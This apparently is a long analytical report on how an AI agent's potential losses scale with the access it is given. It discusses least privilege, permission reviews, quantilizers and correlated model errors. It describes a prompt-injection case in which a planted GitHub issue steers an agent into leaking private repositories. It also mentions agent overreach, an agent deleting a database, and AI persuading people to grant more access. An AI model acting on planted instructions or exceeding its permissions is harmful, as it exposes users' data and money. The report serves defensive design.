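Learning from what people write adds a further distortion for language models, because people have more reason to write about an embezzler than an honest treasurer. An embezzlement can lead to a trial, newspaper articles and perhaps a novel. A model that learned about treasurers mainly from such sources could come to treat theft as more typical of them than it is. The text does contain evidence about people with great access, but how often it describes honesty or theft depends more on what interests readers than on how treasurers behave.

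In the thread about Cohen and Hutter's preprint, Geoffrey Miller worried about which people an AI would imitate. He pointed to radical environmentalists who have called for human extinction or a much smaller population, and to religious extremists and racists who want large groups of people dead. Grilo replied that such groups would not be the ones training the most powerful models, and that most people who argue for a smaller population would not be willing to kill anyone, even if they faced no consequences. He also wondered whether terrorists would remain terrorists with a very capable model. He suspected that they are willing to die largely because their lives are not good, and such a model could make them rich much more easily than it could end humanity.

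If Grilo is right about that, some people are more dangerous with little access than they would be with a lot, and their record overstates the danger of a wealthy AI that imitates them. The record of a clerk who is honest only because the sums are small could understate it. Experiments that give people money or authority at random avoid the selection problem, but usually with far less at stake than a company's main account.

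## The case that access determines how much harm is possible

A shop owner can work out how much a clerk could cost him without knowing whether she is honest. If the till allows refunds of up to $50 and she has time for 40 in a shift, she can cost him at most $2,000 before he counts the cash. The limit is the same for a careless clerk, a thief who knows her password or an AI agent that imitates her. People who protect computer systems usually reason this way. They ask what the most harmful use of an account would be, whoever controlled it, and then try to limit that harm.

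### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, *least privilege*, is that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. According to the paper, its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to honest users as much as to thieves. In one example, an airline lets a reservation agent book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. The airline may not let him print the full passenger list, so that a police request for the list has to go to a manager.

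The actions an account allows set the largest loss an agent can cause with it, whatever the agent's character. Suppose each action *a* causes a loss *c*(*a*), and the agent takes it with probability π(*a*). The expected loss is Σ π(*a*)*c*(*a*), which can never exceed the largest *c*(*a*) among the allowed actions. Careful training can bring the expected loss far below that maximum. If an agent has a one in a million chance of emptying a $2 million account, its expected loss from doing so is only $2. But the largest possible loss is still $2 million, and the owner can reduce it only by changing what the account can do.

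It can be hard to find out what an account can do. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined someone asking whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file. Answering that means checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who may edit that list, and so on. An administrator's account that cannot open the payroll may be able to reset the payroll manager's password and get in that way. Limits on single actions can also give a false idea of what an account can do. An agent that can refund only $50 at a time, with no limit on the number of refunds, can pay out $500,000 in 10,000 refunds.

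### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to advanced AI. They would prefer to start from the abilities and tendencies that could let an AI system escape human control, but they find that researchers disagree about which ones matter, what smaller skills make them up and how strong they would have to be. They therefore focus on what people outside the system decide: its affordances, its permissions and its *deployment context*, meaning the environment it works in and its job there.

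They use a military example to show how deployment context affects risk. They count a system that helps an army select targets as high-stakes, but not one that only transcribes archive documents. They also treat critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes environments. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would refuse deployment whatever the benefits.

For everything else they suggest a series of questions, which a shop could ask about its refund agent. Does the agent need to send email at all? If it has to confirm refunds, what else could it do with an email tool? It could email every customer at once, so the shop should let it reply only to people who have written first. The shop should also ask what else depends on the account the agent pays from, such as the staff's wages.

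Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which a system's aims differ from what people intended, from pure malfunction. They think malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem. This matters for the human-limits argument because even a faithful copy of an honest, sensible clerk can misread $80.00 as $8,000. The payment would fail if the copy could draw only on the till, but it would go through if the copy had access to the main account.

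They expect companies and governments to relax restrictions on access as systems improve, because the restrictions also limit usefulness. They also worry that a more capable system could persuade people to give it further access. Persuasion complicates the whole approach, because a system that can only send messages has very little access itself but can ask someone who has more to act for it. A security review would somehow have to allow for what that person might agree to.

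### Permissions that become dangerous together

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private folders called repositories. A user asks a coding agent to summarize the open issues in one repository. Issues are reports and requests, and strangers can write them on a public repository. The task requires two read-only tools. But if the user has logged the agent in with an older, broad type of credential, it has about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of them can change things.

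Reading strangers' issues, reading private code and publishing are each ordinary parts of programming work, but together they allow theft. In 2025 security researchers reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository could steer an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found there. The attack fails if the agent lacks any one of these three abilities, so a read-only credential limited to the public repository would have stopped it.

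A reviewer who checked the permissions one at a time would probably have approved them all. Reviewing combinations takes far more work, since 40 tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. People with the same permissions were in less danger, because a programmer who finds "copy your private code here" in a stranger's report doesn't treat it as an order. Language models receive instructions and information as one stream of text, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) says that agents unavoidably confuse the two.

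Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out another gap in permission reviews. An agent that cannot open the payroll may still have the authority to approve other people's requests to open it. Anyone who fools the agent into approving a request could then open the payroll, and a check of what the agent can read would not reveal this risk.

Parisel also considers what several agents can do together. Suppose the shop gives one agent the customers' messages and another the refunds. The message agent can't pay anyone, but it writes notes on orders that the refund agent reads before paying. A customer who gets the message agent to write "manager has approved" may therefore get the money. Parisel would draw an arrow from the message agent to the refund agent. An arrow requires that the two agents' combined reach across the company is wide enough, and that either one can write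 something the other reads or the two can message each other.

Parisel measures reach by arranging everything the company owns in a tree, with the company at the top and its departments one level down. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. If order notes belong to sales and the bank ledger to finance, only the whole company contains both, so *D* is 0 and the distance is 1/2. For two files in sales, *D* is 1 and the distance is 1/8. A multiplier between 1 and 2 raises the distance for sensitive resources. Doubling 1/8 gives only 1/4, which is still less than 1/2, so sensitivity never outweighs a boundary between departments.

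The company sets the minimum figure needed for an arrow. If it chooses 1/2, and the refund agent reads the ledger as well as the notes, the message agent gets its arrow. Parisel then counts everything the refund agent can do as part of the message agent's autonomy, including its ability to pay customers. This test is stricter than least privilege, and it may be too strict to be useful. Agents that can message each other count as influencing each other, so if all of a company's agents share one chat channel, each agent's autonomy could include everything that any of them can do. Parisel describes the result as a measure of exposure, does not claim that the influence actually occurs, and illustrates it with an invented company.

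### How much access goes unused

Companies rarely achieve least privilege even for people. Parkinson and colleagues cite two measurements from before AI agents were common. In 2023 Microsoft reported that the accounts it analyzed across several cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. A 2022 study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that run automatically when something happens in a repository, found that 99.8 percent had more privileges than they needed.

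Both figures give every permission equal weight, so an unused right to view a calendar counts as much as an unused right to delete a database. Some rights also exist only for emergencies. Microsoft published its figure while announcing new security features, which gave it a reason to stress the problem. Even so, the gap between permissions held and permissions used is large. An account that uses 1 percent of its 5,000 permissions could lose the other 4,950 without anyone noticing at first.

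Such accounts have not brought most companies down. Parkinson and colleagues say the extra access persists because the people who hold it never use most of it. A bookkeeper may go ten years without opening the screen where she could erase the customer records, because she has her own work to do and may not know she has that right. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in 1975 that in some applications, a code of ethics or a lack of knowledge about computers protects information well enough.

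An agent that takes over the bookkeeper's account may start every task with a description of the screen she never found. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that an agent can use a tool or a piece of data only if it is aware of it. Designers therefore often give agents unrestrained access to a system's resources, including some that the user's request doesn't call for. Parkinson and colleagues note that agents also sometimes pick a tool with more authority than the task needs.

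Excess permissions caused harm when somebody stole a password, because thieves look for everything an account can open. An instruction planted in text an agent reads can let a stranger use the agent's excess permissions in much the same way, without the password.

A good imitator might copy the bookkeeper's habit of not using those rights, and the written record contains plenty of warnings against deleting things. But her habit came partly from not knowing what she could do, so an agent that starts each task with a list of those rights may not keep it.

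### Asking a person first

A company that doesn't want to take permissions away can make the agent ask before it uses them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Parkinson and colleagues cite that post as reporting that users approved 93 percent of the prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so the increase doesn't establish that approval became more automatic.

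Neither figure measures how often people approve something they should have refused. If 3 percent of the requests were bad and users refused exactly those, a 97 percent approval rate would be perfect. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it thinks manual review can become a habit. It offers an alternative in which a model reviews the agent's actions, and reports that this matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, though it was testing its own product. A better reviewer makes a bad command less likely to run, but a command the reviewer misses can do as much harm as before because the account has the same access.

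Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to leave decisions to an automatic reviewer that the user could barely inspect or control. They found no way to set permission rules for the remote web browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates. They also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found that none fully combined low effort for the user, formally precise rules and predictable enforcement.

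People could also write the rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions on a travel day. The day's goals required 11 of them. The other seven were *overreach*, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the traveler's private messages without being asked.

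One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that a model had flagged. The remaining participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Decided on every action | Model flagged actions | Wrote rules first |
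|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment for the actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than those who decided on everything (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had recruited some of the rule-writers later than everyone else, but the result was similar without them.

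Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until the assistant made a request. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for private information. That rule would have blocked only overreach that day, though they couldn't have known this when they wrote it. In 56 cases, the assistant asked to do something that the participant had said before the task it should never do, and participants approved 24 of those requests.

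Only a "never" rule takes access away, since an "ask" rule leaves it in place and relies on how the person judges the request at the time. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the day's goals required. However, the day was a simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages, and people might guard their own bank records more closely. Some of the overreach was also mild. For example, the assistant asked 31 rule-writers whether it could call the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them approved. Many travelers would be glad of such a call.

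Even a strict ban on a type of action needs software that can tell which tools it covers. Yan built a program that sorts tools into categories from their names, descriptions and input formats, and tested it on 120 tools that three people had labeled by hand. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the program let through 14 percent of the tools that the ban should have stopped. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

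### Work that needs broad access

The most practical objection to least privilege is that much useful work needs broad access. In July 2026 one engineer used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Agents rewriting an entire program have to read and change most of its files and run the result. An engineer who had to approve each command from 50 workflows would have had little time for anything else. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted automatic review in Claude Code submit about 25 percent more code changes, so a company that requires manual approval may lose a good deal of output.

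Wu and colleagues tried to reduce permission requests by predicting people's answers. They asked 205 people which personal data they would let an AI assistant share in various situations, and found that people often granted too much or too little. Their software, which learned from each person's past choices and those of similar people, predicted decisions correctly 85.1 percent of the time. That may be good enough for sharing a flight preference, but about 15 wrong decisions in every 100 is too many for bank transfers.

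Parkinson and colleagues suggest giving an agent broad access for short periods. It would start each task with a small set of permissions and borrow extra ones, which would expire. Borrowing would use up a budget that refills slowly. Each permission has a power score, and they suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The budget used per minute is the total score of everything the agent has borrowed, multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination.

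The forbidden combination in the paper's example is the one from the GitHub theft: text from strangers, private data and a way to act on the outside world. When the agent has one of these, φ is 1/3, so the multiplier is 1.5, and when it has two, the multiplier is 3. The system refuses the third no matter how much of the budget remains, and the first two count for the rest of the session even after the agent gives up those permissions.

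An agent fixing a faulty program might borrow permission to read the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then permission to read and write for six minutes at 14, a rate that includes extra units for asking again. That uses 93 units, while borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second example, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private repositories. It collects eight before it has too few units left for a ninth, and the system refuses its attempt to publish them. The owner receives a single request covering 22 more repositories, which ought to look odd when the agent's task is to summarize issues.

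These numbers come from a short simulation with illustrative settings, and Parkinson and colleagues say it is still an open question whether agents would respond to such costs. The guarantees also assume that the agent can act only through the system that lends out permissions, which is false if a tool keeps an old password. Large jobs also run into the forbidden combination for legitimate reasons. An agent that moves private code into a public repository would need an exception from the owner or a trusted step that cleans the code first, so a person would again have to click "approve" for some of the most useful work.

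### Harm within the permissions a task needs

Suppose the shop gives its agent only the access it needs. The agent can only pay refunds, of at most $200 each, and no more than 300 a day, which is what the busiest days require. It can still lose $60,000 a day without exceeding its permissions. Permission rules can't distinguish a swindler's refund from an honest customer's, because both are the same operation on the same account. The shop could lower the limit to 100 refunds a day, but then it would turn away honest customers on busy days.

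Parkinson and colleagues likewise note that their proposal, which limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, does not limit harm directly, since an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. They would therefore forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one. An agent with a legitimate need to change a database can also delete it, and Stix and colleagues mention a case in which an agent did so.

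Reasoning only from the worst case also treats very different agents alike. A treasurer with a 1 in 10 million chance of stealing has the same access as a treasurer with a 1 in 10 chance. A company that considered only what a treasurer could do would never hire one. Companies hire treasurers because they have some idea how likely theft is and because they add second signatures and audits. To give an agent the same access, a company would need a similar idea of how often the agent errs. The refund agent's permissions limit the shop's losses to $60,000 a day, but the actual loss depends on how many swindlers come and how many of them the agent believes.

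## How unchanged behavior produces larger losses

The expected loss from one decision, Σ π(*a*)*c*(*a*), depends on the probability π(*a*) of each action and the loss *c*(*a*) it causes. An imitation learner copies the probabilities from people, but the losses depend on the access a company later gives it.

Suppose a clerk is fooled by one in five lying customers and can refund at most $50. Each liar then costs the shop up to $10 on average. If an agent is fooled just as often but can refund $5,000, each liar costs the shop up to $1,000 on average.

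### How often each situation arises

Access can also change how many liars turn up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, distinguish what a policy does in each situation from its *occupancy measure*, which is how often it ends up in each situation and takes each action there. They write a policy's average reward as a sum over situations and actions, with each reward weighted by that frequency. With costs in place of rewards, the expected loss per decision is

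Σ *d*(*s*) π(*a* | *s*) *c*(*s*, *a*),

where *d*(*s*) is the share of decisions that the agent makes in situation *s*. Imitation supplies only the middle factor.

Suppose a clerk handles requests for $50 from the till, one customer in 1,000 is a swindler, and one lie in five works. One request in 5,000 then ends in fraud, and the expected loss is one cent per request. If an AI agent handles requests for $5,000 from the main account, swindlers will make more effort, so suppose they send one request in 20. One request in 100 then ends in fraud, even though the agent treats each kind of customer exactly as the clerk did. Fraud happens 50 times as often and each fraud costs 100 times as much, so the expected loss per request rises to $50.

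Laidlaw and colleagues study a different problem, in which an agent pursues a flawed measure of success, but their experiments suggest that it matters whether a constraint covers only an agent's actions or also the situations in which it acts. They tried to keep agents close to a trusted reference policy by penalizing either unusual actions or unusual combinations of situation and action. In simulations that included traffic control and blood sugar regulation, penalizing unusual combinations led to better results on the true objective every time. The penalty on actions alone was hard to tune in some simulations.

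### One wrong payment in 2,000

In an example involving honest mistakes rather than fraud, a clerk sends one payment in 2,000 to the wrong recipient, and an agent that learned from her has the same error rate.

| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misdirecting a payment | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Payments a year | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Average payment | $200 | $20,000 |
| Expected wrong payments a year | 1 | 100 |
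| Expected loss a year | $200 | $2 million |

The agent makes 100 times as many payments as the clerk and each is 100 times as large, so it loses 10,000 times as much. The table assumes that nobody recovers the money and that large payments are wrong as often as small ones. The clerk makes no wrong payments in about 37 percent of years, so her employer may well think she doesn't make mistakes.

The agent is no more careless than the clerk. Both lose 0.05 percent of the money they handle, but the agent handles $4 billion a year and the clerk handles $400,000, so the agent loses $2 million and the clerk loses $200. A company would also have lost $2 million if it had employed a hundred clerks with the same error rate to pay out the $4 billion.

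That comparison is fair only if people are as careless with $20,000 as with $200. Most companies have somebody check large payments more closely, so the error rate on those was probably lower before the agent arrived. An agent that learned mainly from small payments may handle every payment the same way. The company would then lose more than it did before, even if the agent copied the clerk's handling of small payments perfectly.

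### Rare acts over many decisions

Some acts are so rare that a shop may never have seen one, such as paying out the whole balance because of a forged letter. If the agent does this with probability *p* at each independent decision, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one occurrence in 100,000 decisions is about 10 percent. The clerk, at 2,000 payments a year, would take 50 years to make that many decisions, while the agent takes six months. Fifty such agents make 10 million decisions in a year, which raises the chance to 99.995 percent.

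The company is unlikely to find out beforehand. If it tests the agent on 1,000 decisions, the chance of seeing the act even once is 0.1 percent. It would need about three million test decisions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial way around this. The researchers measure the probability that a test question will produce the bad behavior, rather than just recording whether it did. Many questions that seem harmless have a small probability above zero. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above a given value falls in roughly a straight line as that value rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score of the worst question in a much larger set.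 In one comparison, they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Their method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask later. That assumption would fail if an agent were tested on questions from the till and then given the main account, because nobody at a till asks for $80,000.

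Jones and colleagues also find that a few requests often account for much of the risk. An average risk of one in a million could mean that every request carries that risk, or that one request in 10,000 carries a 1 percent risk and the rest carry none. The shop's expected losses from ordinary customers are the same either way. But a swindler who finds one of the risky requests can repeat it, and his chance of succeeding at least once is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. A clerk would grow suspicious long before then, but an agent that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones may never notice.

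### The quantilizer and its bound

So far the agent has only copied people, but companies usually want it to do somewhat better than the people it copies. A *quantilizer* is a proposed way to allow this while limiting the risk. Jessica Taylor introduced it in a paper that her employer, the AI research institute MIRI, summarized in 2015. The quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, the probability that people would choose each action. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks at random from those in proportion to how often people choose them. With *q* = 0.1 it imitates the best tenth of what people do, and with *q* = 1 it imitates all of it.

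The bound on its cost takes a few lines to derive. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of *q*, so it divides each one by *q* to make them add up to 1. An action it discards gets probability 0. (If the cutoff falls in the middle of an action, that action gets something in between.) Every action therefore has a probability *Q*(*a*) that satisfies

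*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Multiply both sides by the cost *c*(*a*), which is never negative, and add up over all actions:

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

A quantilizer's expected losses are at most 1/*q* times those of the people whose behavior it samples from, which is 10 times for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions cause losses.

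Suppose purchasing clerks choose a swindler once in 1,000 purchases, and his quote is always the cheapest. An agent that minimizes price chooses him every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the cheapest tenth of the clerks' choices, so it chooses him once in 100 purchases. If he steals a $500 deposit each time, the clerks lose an average of 50 cents per purchase and the quantilizer loses an average of $5.

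Now the company gives the quantilizer an account from which it pays deposits of $500,000. If the clerks would choose the swindler just as often with these deposits, they would lose an average of $500 per purchase, and the quantilizer would lose $5,000. The bound still holds, because the quantilizer loses ten times what the clerks would. But if the company used the 50-cent average from its clerks' records, it would expect to lose at most $5 per purchase, which is 1,000 times too low. To use the bound correctly, the company has to know what people would do with the large account and how much they would lose, and the clerks' records contain neither.

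The same gap appears in the formal conditions of *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). The paper splits an agent's performance into a score that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the demonstrations' average hidden loss is at most *k*, and no action has a hidden benefit, then a quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most *k*/*q*. A good teacher may forget to mention a danger, but her own behavior should show how to avoid it. A clerk at a till can show how to avoid only the dangers that exist at a till, so a *k* based on her behavior may be far too small for the main account.

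Carey also shows that if hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, the guarantee disappears for everything except exact imitation. For example, suppose a shop's clerks give credit to customers in trouble. Some never pay, others stay loyal for decades, and overall the shop breaks even. A quantilizer that picks the loans that look best on paper might keep the ones that go unpaid and leave out the ones that win loyal customers.

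Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games. In one, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, while the real aim was to stay up and move forward. An agent that maximized the points leaned over and fell. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation. In the other two games, one with a car between two hills and one with a pinball table, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. In all three games, they beat the agent that maximized points. The human demonstrators had the same controls as the agents, so the experiments do not test what happens when access grows.

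### Actions that no clerk could take

The clerks never made a foreign transfer, because the till had no such option. The base probability of a foreign transfer is zero, and zero divided by *q* is still zero, so an exact quantilizer would never make one. Carey proves that an agent loses the guarantee completely if it gives such an action even a small probability. The demonstrations put no limit on the cost of an action that nobody took, so that cost could outweigh everything else.

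A real agent has only a predictor's estimate of the base distribution, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this estimate leaves some probability on actions that no person would take. That probability depends on how much longer a program must be to predict those actions. Suppose one program predicts that the clerk will always behave as usual, and another adds a clause predicting that she will send money abroad once she has access to the main account. An idealized predictor halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so if the clause takes 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. More records from the till don't reduce that fraction, because both programs predict those records identically.

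During reinforcement learning, the penalty for adopting a behavior stays low even if the predictor gives that behavior a probability of only one in a million. If the predictor gives a behavior a probability of *p*, the penalty for making it certain is log(1/*p*), measured in *nats*, a unit based on natural logarithms. For one in a million, that is about 14 nats. The penalty applies once for the whole run, however much reward the behavior then brings in.

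Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies, which Mixtral wrote, sounded positive. The agent's total penalty for the conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. The scoring program counted an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward.

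A difference of 10 nats from Mixtral is enough for an agent to always do something that Mixtral would do in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a student's worries with repeated silence. If they are right, their agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the people Mixtral had learned from. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had not learned well enough. The inhuman behavior was also harmless, since a silent teacher can at worst seem rude.

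Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with the cautious learner from the travel agency example. As long as the true model of the clerk is among the models the learner keeps, an action she would never take has zero probability, and no agent with a finite penalty can take it. They do not know how to build a practical version for large language models. A shop that had one would also need someone to make the decisions it hands back, and for the main account that person would have to be a treasurer.

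### Ordinary steps with an extraordinary total

A clerk can order up to $5,000 of goods without a second signature, and she places an order of about $4,900 a few times a week. An agent that takes over purchasing receives 400 such requests in an afternoon and approves them all, for a total of $1.96 million. The clerk would have placed any one of these orders. But at ten minutes each, 400 would take her 67 hours, and her manager or the supplier would have questioned them well before she finished.

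An ideal imitator would take into account how many orders it had already placed, because what a person does next depends on what has already happened. A clerk who had somehow placed 399 orders since lunch would probably stop and ask whether something was wrong. But no clerk has ever been in that position, so the learner has to extrapolate what one would do. If the company runs each order as a separate conversation, the agent doesn't even have the record of earlier orders that would make it stop.

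The quantilizer has a similar weakness. Its bound of 1/*q* applies to a single choice, and over *T* choices the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of up to (1/*q*)^*T*. Suppose a clerk decides 20 times a week whether to pay a supplier now or wait, and she chooses each about half the time. If she paid all 20 immediately, no money would be left for Friday's wages. Choosing at random, she would do this about once in a million weeks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 whose goal is to please suppliers pays all 20 immediately, because paying now is always in the better half of her choices. Although this only doubles the probability of each payment, the quantilizer misses payroll every week.

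This is one reason why, according to MIRI's summary, Taylor finds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they play repeatedly. If the harm from 20 payments is the sum of 20 separate harms, the factor for the whole week stays at 1/*q*. It can grow only when the harm comes from the combination of payments, as it does with the wages. A quantilizer could avoid the problem by choosing among whole weeks instead of single payments, but it would need a reliable base distribution over weeks, and even a large company has few weeks on record compared with single payments.

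### Spending caps and reversible actions

Because payments usually vary a great deal in size, a cap can remove most of the expected loss with little extra work. Suppose that 198,000 of the agent's 200,000 payments a year average $2,000 each, and the other 2,000 average $1.8 million. The overall average is still about $20,000. With one error in every 2,000 payments, the expected annual loss is $198,000 on the small payments and $1.8 million on the large ones. If the company caps the agent at $100,000 per payment and has its treasurer make the larger ones, the agent's expected loss falls by about 90 percent, and the treasurer has to make eight payments each working day.

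A cap can also apply to accumulated losses. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives a formal version for an agent that is learning in an unfamiliar environment and has a trusted policy to fall back on. At each step, the agent adds its losses so far to an estimate of the further losses if the trusted policy finished the run. Before that total exceeds a fixed cap, the agent hands control to the trusted policy for the rest of the run. This keeps the expected loss over the whole run within the cap.

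A shop could use the same rule and hand refunds back to the clerks before the day's expected losses exceed $1,000. But the guarantee depends on observing costs when they occur, and a shop may discover a fraudulent refund only weeks later. It also depends on a good estimate of what the fallback would cost. The shop has that estimate for clerks working at the till but would not have one if they had to take over the main account.

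Mistakes in reversible actions cost less if someone catches them in time. Suppose the bank recovers 95 percent of a misdirected payment if the company reports it within a day. If the company reports every error within a day, the expected loss from the agent's errors falls from $2 million a year to $100,000. If it catches only half of them in time, the loss is still $1.05 million. These errors are hard to notice because the agent makes only about 100 of them among 200,000 payments, and the people who receive the money may keep quiet.

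### Independent and shared errors

When errors are correlated, the expected loss stays the same but the worst year is much worse. Suppose 1,000 shops each use a refund agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $50,000 to some trick. Their combined expected loss is $50,000 a year. If their errors are independent, an insurer with $250,000 in reserve can pay every claim in all but about one year in 1,700. If all the shops run the same model and the trick works on all of them or none, they lose $50 million together in one year out of 1,000, which bankrupts the insurer.

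A thousand clerks are unlikely to all fail in the same way, because they have different temperaments and have heard different stories. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they give each possible response nearly the same probability when they receive the same message. They also share whatever the model learned to do in situations that no person recorded. If one clerk in ten would misuse a shop's main account, about 100 of 1,000 shops with one clerk each would have a dishonest clerk. If training has a one in ten chance of producing a model that would misuse the account, and all 1,000 shops use copies of that model, either every shop has a dishonest agent or none does.

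*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their errors should be somewhat less correlated.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much less. They had ten copies of a small language model bet against a market price on the answers to quiz questions, many of them about common misconceptions. The correlation ρ between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean that they always fail together. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth:

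*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

For ten copies this comes to about 1.4. Adding more copies barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. Groups of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were all about as accurate as a single copy. Copies of different models had a correlation of 0.40.

The correlation matters when a company uses one agent to check another. Suppose a second agent reviews each payment with the same error rate of 1 in 2,000, and a payment goes wrong only if both agents are wrong.

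| Reviewer | Chance that both are wrong | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 | $2 million |
| Copy of the same model (ρ = 0.70) | about 1 in 2,900 | $1.4 million |
| Different model (ρ = 0.40) | about 1 in 5,000 | $800,000 |
| Independent reviewer | 1 in 4 million | $1,000 |

Begin and colleagues measured these correlations on quiz questions with two answer choices, which the models got wrong about 30 percent of the time, and the results may not carry over to rare mistakes with payments. But even with a much weaker correlation, at ρ = 0.05, the company would lose about $101,000 a year, roughly a hundred times as much as with an independent reviewer.

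Training that makes a model a better assistant seems to increase this correlation. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after *preference optimization*, a training stage that makes the answers people prefer more likely. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The base model learned from a huge variety of people, but preference optimization pushes all its copies toward the same preferred answer. Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

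Buying models from several companies may prevent fewer shared errors than a buyer would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random guessing would have matched a third of the time. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, matched on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, whoever made them. A company that buys the two best models on the market could therefore get two that fail on the same cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research that found many equally accurate models for the same task that disagree about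 individual cases, so a buyer who tests for disagreement might still find a suitable pair.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked at random, about 0.3 percent would have gotten none. But some applicants may have been a poor match for the job, and careful human recruiters would have turned them down everywhere too.

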